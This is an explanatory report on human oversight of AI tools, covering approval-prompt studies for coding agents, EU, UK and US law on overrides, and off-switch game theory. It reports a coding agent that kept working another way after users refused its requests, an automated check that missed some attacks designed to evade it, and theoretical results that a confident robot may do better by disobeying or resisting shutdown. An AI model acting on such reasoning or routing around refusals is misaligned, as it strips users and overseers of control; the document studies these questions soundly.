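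Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. Some people who switch from manual approval to the automated check were therefore not approving every command before they switched.

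Anthropic's February 2026 usage study gave a more favourable account of experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop). Anthropic interprets these results as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

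Other explanations also fit the numbers. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so all new users started with it, whatever they preferred. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Users who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually confident from the start, and warier users may have stopped using the product.

People also interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, 65% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A 9% interruption rate therefore shows that people are paying some attention, but nobody knows how many turns they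 should have interrupted but didn't. Even an attentive user would probably have been too late to stop an action like the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database.

People also seem to supervise less as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls from its customers' software, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. It is not known whether Claude Code stops at the right moments.

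The two Anthropic studies are compatible. The August experiment measured whether people refuse a bad request, and the February study measured how often they stop an agent that is already working. A developer can be bad at the first and reasonably good at the second, particularly when the mistake is a wrong approach to a program rather than one destructive command.

### Rules written in advance

People might do better if they decided what an agent may do before any requests arrived. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tasks after it. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks, such as booking the ride to the airport, and 7 were overreach,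 such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Yan publicly registered the main comparisons before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

The experiment compared three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that were overreach. The third group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

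| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action, and this gap remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap of about 14 points between rules and model review was no longer significant after the correction.

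Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a request came up. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let only 15 actions run, and "never" rules stopped the other 31. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every instance of overreach without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though they could not have known in advance which requests they would get that day.

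It is unclear why this group approved so much when asked. People who had chosen "never" for a category did not see prompts about it, so the more permissive participants answered them. That cannot explain the whole difference, because the group blocked less overreach even when actions blocked by the "never" rules are counted. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already done the checking, but the experiment did not test this.

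Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task did not require but a traveller might welcome. Others are harder to defend. People in the rules group were prompted 56 times about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone after random assignment had ended. Among those assigned at random, only 16 had written rules, but the gap was similar, at 25 points. The session took about 11 minutes, and no real money or data was at risk.

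The result also casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts alone make people more careful. The group with model review answered eight fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, but it blocked no more overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully a developer would answer the two-hundredth prompt of the day.

Even so, the people who approved each action refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but some of the differences may help explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words and included the recipient, the amount or the data involved, whereas someone reading a shell command has to work out the consequences. Overreach was also common in Yan's simulated day, at seven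 actions out of 18, so participants had good reason to watch for it.

People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the rules group and the others. A company could not have told from such ratings that one arrangement protected its users less.

### What developers report about themselves

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance, so being careful with code seems to have little to do with being careful with actions.

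Respondents were most cautious about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved such requests without close review. They were least cautious about access to the internet and connected services, where the figure was 36%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards.

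Knowing about the risks did not make people more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. People who use agents heavily probably hear of more incidents and also approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. More publicity about accidents is therefore unlikely to help much.

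Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the lines that have changed in a file, less often approved four kinds of action without close review, among them destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The survey cannot show that inspecting diffs makes people more careful, because careful people may simply inspect more diffs.

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly how people deal with permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). Time pressure made people less careful. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything.

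Respondents probably check less carefully than these figures suggest. In Anthropic's experiment, nearly seven in eight testers approved the dangerous command, even though it was the kind of request that most developers say they check more closely. Both surveys also relied on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise suspect.

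Refusing a request does not always stop an agent. One practitioner in the interviews refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose that tools let users specify whether they are refusing one action, such as opening a file of passwords, or every approach that needs a password.

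### Designs that make an override effective

The studies support some designs better than others:

| Design | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about the particular output | Doctors scored 7.6 points higher | Tested |
| Fewer prompts, otherwise unchanged | Yan found no more overreach blocked in a short session | Tested, no benefit found |
| An automated check of each command | It blocked 89% of dangerous commands, people 13.6% | Tested by its maker |
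| Decisions about whole plans | Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests | Observed in use |
| A display of the exact changes | Developers who inspect diffs report closer review | Observed in a survey |
| Prompts that state whether an action can be undone | Salerno and colleagues recommend it | Proposed |
| A countdown to cancel, or an undo afterwards | Yan recommends it for reversible actions | Proposed |
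| Narrower rules, for instance for one recipient | Yan recommends it | Proposed |

Fewer and larger decisions look promising mainly because of how people treat plans. Salerno and colleagues also mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. That supports placing a few decisions at sensible points in a job, but the preference doesn't show how many mistakes people catch. A plan also rarely lists every command. A user who approves "clean up the old files" can't tell that the agent will later delete the wrong folder, so something else has to check the commands.

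The best evidence for showing users the consequences comes from the doctors, who did better when a signal marked which advice to doubt. Yan's plain-language prompts may have helped in the same way, but all three groups saw them, so the experiment did not test how people would have done without them. More information does not always help. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read. A prompt that states "this deletes 4,000 customer records and there is no backup" is shorter than a log and more useful for making the decision.

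Making steps reversible has the least experimental support, but the argument for it is the simplest. If the effects can be undone, a user who approves a bad command by reflex can still override it later. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses they called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

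A sensible combination would leave routine commands to an automated check, make as many steps as possible reversible, and ask the user about the plan and the few actions that can't be undone. None of these studies tested the combination as a whole. One part of it may be risky. Yan suggests that a tool could learn from repeated approvals and offer the user a standing rule, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can come from fatigue. For example, a tool that learned from Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth prompt would treat approvals given out of fatigue as a preference for allowing almost any command.

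## How the law requires an override

Lawmakers, like designers, face the problem that an override does little if nobody uses it well. Four sets of rules address this differently. The EU's AI Act requires an override in certain systems. Data protection law in the EU and, in newer wording, the UK restricts decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. In the United States, medical software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, a professional can check the basis of its recommendations.

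### The duty to build an override

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its override rule, Article 14, applies only to *high-risk* systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as hiring staff or controlling borders. A coding agent or an email assistant does not become high-risk merely because it works alone, so Article 14 does not cover many of the most independent tools on sale.

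The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be in a position to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

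The duty falls first on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, then requires the customer, which the Act calls the *deployer*, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules cover most of what makes an override effective, including knowledge, authority and means, but they don't mention time. A provider could argue that a stop button and a clear screen are enough, while a regulator could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system, as the article requires, with two seconds per case. Because the measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, a system that sends messages would presumably have to let people block a message before it is sent.

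A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%, but if the same resemblance misleads both, the figure could stay close to 30%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those areas can be especially harmful because it may lead to an arrest.

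None of these duties applies yet. Under the original timetable, stand-alone high-risk systems had to comply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
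|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first group includes systems for employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

### When a score becomes a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent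 cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company might try to avoid this rule by calculating a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

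The Court had to decide whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. It reached its answer in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. The score affected the woman significantly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

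A score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also wanted the person concerned to be able to get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's decision counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain it because it usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Under the ruling, the law treats the score as action rather than assistance, although the loan application stays open until a clerk decides. The Court looked at what usually happens after the score is issued. A clerk who refuses nearly everyone with a low score has little influence on the result, even if the clerk has to click to refuse each one.

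This approach protects people from an override that exists only in name, but it makes a tool's legal status depend on its customers. The same score could count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another that weighs it against other evidence. A high rate of agreement with the score also doesn't show whether staff exercised their own judgment. A careful clerk might refuse 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants after reading every file because the score is accurate. The Court did not have to distinguish between these possibilities. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

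The ruling still allowed credit scoring of this kind, but only under one of the three exceptions, and it left the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid authorisation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated unless a human plays a meaningful part in it. The new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

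A clerk who approves every score without looking is therefore not meaningfully involved in the decision. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but a government minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases count.

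The UK law is stricter than the old wording about what a human must contribute, but it lets machines do more alone. The EU forbids significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them if the organisation informs people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

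For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore does not count as entirely automated if an officer could reject the result, even if the officer never does. The same Act accepts a nominal override in intelligence work, although it requires something close to an effective one in ordinary life.

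The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the general rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March and took comments until 29 May. It also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Its work on recruitment suggests that organisations misjudge their own tools. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, many employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that often no human was meaningfully involved. A draft ICO impact assessment likewise found that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

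### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and may have to clear or approve before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some *clinical decision support*, software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

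Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient, and does not direct the professional's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

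The FDA recommends that software makers meet the last criterion by telling professionals in plain language which inputs the software uses, how the method was developed and tested, and which information about the current patient is missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers explain its purpose, and the doctor has enough time to consider the suggestions and is free to ignore them. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device, because the doctor cannot see which details in the patient's record it considered or which mattered most.

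The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. The deciding factor is whether the particular decision leaves time for review.

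The January revision also relaxed the policy on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may therefore recommend a single antibiotic without FDA review when it is the only appropriate one. This spares doctors a list padded with poor alternatives but gives them less reason to stop and compare. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The head of the agency said they were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation".

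Article 14 of the AI Act makes an override one of the requirements for a regulated product, whereas under the FDA's Cures Act test, the chance of independent review is a reason not to regulate the product as a device. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a maker can qualify by giving doctors the means to check the software's recommendations, even if some doctors never do.

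### One triage tool under four rules

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a tool to decide who sees a doctor first. It reads the nurse's notes on each patient, including age, symptoms and a single blood pressure reading, and assigns a priority from one to five. That priority sets the patient's place in the queue unless the nurse changes it. A man with mild chest pain is given a four, which means a three-hour wait. The nurse is allowed to move him up and can do so from a menu, but has only about a minute to decide.

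The ranking counts as action because the queue changes even if the nurse does nothing. It would be assistance if the nurse had to enter each priority by hand. None of the four rules depends on whether the tool acts or assists.

Under the AI Act, the tool is high-risk either way, because the list adopted in 2024 includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care. From 2 December 2027, its provider would have to make sure that a nurse can understand, override and stop it. The menu meets part of that duty, but it is debatable whether one minute is enough for effective oversight. The tool might also be part of a regulated medical device, in which case the later date would apply.

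Under the **GDPR**, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the tool is making the decisions if the nurses accept nearly every ranking unread. A three-hour wait with a possible heart attack surely affects someone significantly. The comparison with *SCHUFA* is not exact, because one hospital both produces and uses the ranking, so no second company could withhold an explanation. If the rankings are automated decisions, the hospital would also need the patients' explicit consent, which an unconscious patient cannot give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the rankings rest on health data.

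The answer is similar under **UK law**, but the wording is more direct. The ICO's draft guidance uses nearly the same example, and classes the use of a predicted risk level to triage patients without meaningful human involvement as automated decision-making. If two nurses on one shift use the same tool, and one examines each patient while the other accepts every ranking, only the second nurse's decisions would count as automated and fall under the restrictions on health data.

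Under the FDA's guidance, the tool is almost certainly a device, however careful the nurses are. The agency's examples of devices include an algorithm that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. It counts as a device because it gives a specific and urgent direction, and a better menu would not change that.

| Rule | If nurses examine every patient | If nurses accept every ranking |
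|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk, and an override is compulsory | High-risk, and an override is compulsory |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not an automated decision | Probably an automated decision, forbidden without an exception |
| UK, Article 22A | Not an automated decision | An automated decision, restricted because it uses health data |
| FDA guidance | Regulated device | Regulated device |

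The AI Act and the FDA classify the product, so its maker can find out how it is classified before selling it. European and British data protection laws classify the decision, so the hospital has to watch how its staff work. A regulator who looked only at the product could miss a department where nobody reads the rankings. One who looked only at decisions might not learn of a badly designed tool until patients had waited too long.

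The rules also differ in who can override the tool. Article 14 gives that power to the nurse. Data protection law can give the man with chest pain a right to human intervention and to contest his ranking, but a complaint upheld a month later will not shorten his wait. The FDA's guidance gives neither of them an override, although the agency may examine the tool before the hospital can buy it.

The rules apply differently to less urgent work. The FDA intends not to enforce its device rules for software that sorts patients with chronic back pain between conservative treatment and a surgeon, if the software meets the remaining conditions. The AI Act's entry for emergency triage would not cover such software either, though the rules for medical devices might. The choice of care could still matter more to the patient than three hours in a waiting room.

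### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise tools that governments should not be using.

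The second flaw is that a promise to have an official review every case can overcome objections to a tool without improving it. An agency can then use a tool that is too unreliable or too controversial to decide alone. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a secret risk-scoring formula when sentencing offenders, partly because judges were free to disagree with the score. If the reviewers then miss most of the errors, the public has a flawed tool and a false sense of security.

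Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the person overseeing the system. When a patient dies in the queue, the vendor can say that its software only made a recommendation, and the hospital can say that the nurse had the final word. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. SCHUFA made a milder version of this argument when it told the woman that its customers made the decisions.

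One of several replies is that Green generalises too far. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who had other information to check the scores against, departed from faulty scores more often than from sound ones. Doctors and coding testers did much worse. The contrast supports a narrower rule that a government may count on human review only where reviewers have independent information and time to use it. The triage nurse can get independent information by looking at the patient, but has only a minute to use it.

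Another reply is that the law has moved beyond the rules Green criticised. The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's attempt to pass responsibility to the banks, and UK law no longer treats an automated decision as a human one because a person rubber-stamped it. Article 14 requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. These changes make it harder to present a nominal override as a real one, but they do not show that people can override a system effectively. The doctors who were misled by flawed advice had completed a course on judging AI's answers critically.

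Human review can serve purposes besides catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to protect the dignity of those affected or to slow a process down. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person, even if the outcome stays the same. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't help an agency that has justified a risky tool by promising that people will correct it.

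Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution, not removing the human and letting the tool run. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and adoption would require democratic approval. His proposal concerns governments. A private bank has no voters, so a regulator would have to take their place.

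None of the four rules requires evidence that people catch the software's mistakes. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee but does not itself require a trial of how well they do so. The FDA may request usability tests if it doubts that professionals can review a program's reasoning, but it has no specific recommendations on which tests would be enough. Requiring evidence would add cost and delay, which would burden small hospitals most, and staff may perform better in a simulation than in ordinary work because they know someone is watching. Several hospitals could share one trial, however, and repeat it when the software or the staffing changes.

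For the triage tool, such a trial could use 1,000 past cases in which doctors later established the right priority. Suppose the tool ranks 50 of them wrongly. The nurses correct 20 of these but also change 30 rankings that were right. That leaves 60 errors instead of 50, even though the override works as designed. The trial would also have to record how serious each error was. If the nurses moved patients with heart attacks up the list and wrongly moved down only people with sprained ankles, their overrides would still be worth having.

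## The case for override as the central test, and the objections

The nurses in the imaginary trial could change every ranking, and they still left the department with 60 errors instead of 50. That is awkward for anyone who wants to judge tools mainly by whether a person can override everything they produce. There is nevertheless a good argument for that test:

1. Nobody can find all of a tool's errors and mistaken aims before people start using it.
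2. The person who uses the tool knows their own ends and answers for the result.
3. An override limits the loss from a bad output, provided someone can still correct it.
4. So if a person can override every output of a tool, that person remains in charge.

### How well the premises hold up

Some errors and mistaken aims almost certainly come to light only in use, at least for tools that do many things. An instruction can sound right and leave out something important. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. Circumstances can also change after a tool has passed its tests, as in Shajari's example of a trading agent in a disrupted market. The premise is weaker for narrow tools, such as a function that adds sales tax to a price, which a programmer can test so thoroughly that nobody needs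 to check its answers. Even where the premise holds, it shows only that someone or something must be able to correct the tool later, such as the maker with an update or a second program that blocks bad actions.

People generally know their own goals better than a tool does. The first translator knew how much her old friend mattered to her, though her mailbox may have contained little sign of it. But people can know what they want without knowing which output will bring it about. A programmer who wants to keep the customer records may approve a hard-to-read command that deletes them. Neth adds that people sometimes lie about their preferences, even to themselves. Having to answer for the result gives a person a strong claim to an override, but it does not make them better at using one. And when a tool decides about someone else, as in triage, the patient's goals matter more than the nurse's.

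Whether an override limits the loss depends on timing. A user who refuses a deletion beforehand loses nothing, but one who notices it ten seconds later may be unable to recover the data. An override therefore limits the loss when the output waits for the user's approval or can be undone. In other cases, it helps only as far as a later decision can repair the damage.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion requires an effective override, not just a working button. The premises also don't show that an effective override should be the central test, because a tool could leave its user completely in charge and still be useless or harm a stranger.

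### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put the core of the argument into mathematics. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. U can be positive or negative. The human knows it, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot's sole goal is to do what is best for the human, and it has three options:

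- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

A faultless human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with losses counted as zero. Without asking, the robot has to choose one option for all cases, so the best it can achieve is the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is worth at least as much because the human chooses the better option in each case. It is strictly better if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both a gain and a loss.

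Neth illustrates this with a software assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice accepts 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, there is already a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, and asking raises the average value only from 40 to 40.5.

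This result is appealing because it doesn't assume a hostile or badly made tool. Even a tool designed purely for the user's benefit does better by leaving the decision to a user who knows more about what would benefit them. But the result assumes that the user never makes a mistake, that asking has no downside, and that the user knows everything the tool knows.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the last assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

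| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but doesn't say which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about new code. Always asking is therefore not the best policy, even with a perfectly rational user.

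Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the user can make every decision without loss. In the example, a prompt that names the system the code was written for would let the user approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, which is worth 2. The example therefore counts more against uninformative prompts than against asking. But they also found that letting the user and the assistant exchange only a little information can make it optimal for the assistant to ask less often.

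### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose a coding agent proposes an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. A faultless check would block the action only when it is harmful, raising the average to 9.

A real person refuses only some of the bad actions and also refuses some good ones. If they refuse a share *c* of the bad actions and a share *f* of the good ones, the prompt changes the average value by 5*c* − 9*f* compared with not asking. Nobody has measured *f*. The table assumes that everyone except the faultless person wrongly refuses 3% of good actions, and takes the other catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands:

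| Who checks | Bad actions caught | Average value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 4.00 | none |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.98 | −0.02 |
| A person, averaged over the session | 13.6% | 4.41 | +0.41 |
| The automated check | 89% | 8.18 | +4.18 |
| A faultless person | 100% | 9.00 | +5.00 |

The prompt breaks even at a catch rate of 5.4%, where 5*c* equals 0.27. A tired reviewer falls just below that rate and makes things slightly worse. The average reviewer helps, but only if the time and attention a prompt takes are valued at less than 0.41. Garber and colleagues note that the original result about deferring also requires that asking impose no burden.

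The break-even rate depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If a backup reduces the loss from 50 to 5, acting without asking is worth 8.5, and a reviewer has to catch 54% of the bad actions for the prompt to be worthwhile. Most people would do better to skip the prompt and rely on the backup.

If the loss is 500, acting without asking is worth −41, so the agent should not act. Adding a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad actions only improves this to about −34. The reviewer would have to catch more than 82% for acting to be better than doing nothing. A company that relies on a human approving every step to protect something this valuable would therefore do better to deny the agent access, unless its reviewers are far more careful than Anthropic's testers.

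### When the tool knows better

If people make mistakes, a tool might serve them better by sometimes refusing to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off-switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the gain from asking is

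σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how much more likely the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess. Asking is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers closely follow what is good for them, but not when the robot is confident and the human answers almost at random, as a toddler would. Similarly, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which allows for any pattern of human error, finds that a robot has less reason to accept shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

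Obedience in general has the same drawback. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that treats orders as evidence of what its owner wants and then does whatever seems best for the owner. They proved that the best such robot follows every order only if the owner is perfectly rational, and that otherwise it serves the owner better by sometimes disobeying.

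Mirsky concludes from cases like the guide dog that a guide robot could accept the next turn its owner asks for, recognise that the route leads to a crossing the owner can't safely use, and propose another way. That leaves the owner free to decide. Another of her examples goes further, with a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. This undoes the user's override. The user may have been careless, but may also have been quoting an old contract exactly as written.

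The override was supposed to protect people from a tool with mistaken aims. Letting the tool decide when to defer weakens that protection, because a tool with mistaken aims will also misjudge when its user is wrong. In Neth's second hotel example, if Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of not reflecting her real preference, the assistant does better by its own estimate if it books without asking. That may be harmless for a hotel, but a system could be equally confident in a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange, and it would go ahead without asking for the same reason. Whether it asks depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, which designers find as hard to get right as its goals.

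Milli and colleagues reach a similar position despite their theorem. If a robot's model of its owner's preferences leaves out something the owner cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can perform worse than one that obeys blindly. Such models will certainly be incomplete, so the researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

A better reviewer than the user may still be available. A parent can hold the override for a toddler, and an automated check can catch dangerous commands that a developer would approve. Neither requires the tool to review itself. However, in a test by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic found that its check missed 12% of attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements. More importantly, the check is much better at detecting whether a command is destructive than whether the developer still wants the project. People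 can therefore hand over much of the search for technical errors while keeping the final decision about what the tool is for.

### When there is no time

Aviation has gone further than most fields in telling people when not to override. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system only gives advice, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow it immediately, even if air traffic control has told them something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, expects pilots to respond to the first advisory within five seconds and to most later ones within two and a half seconds.

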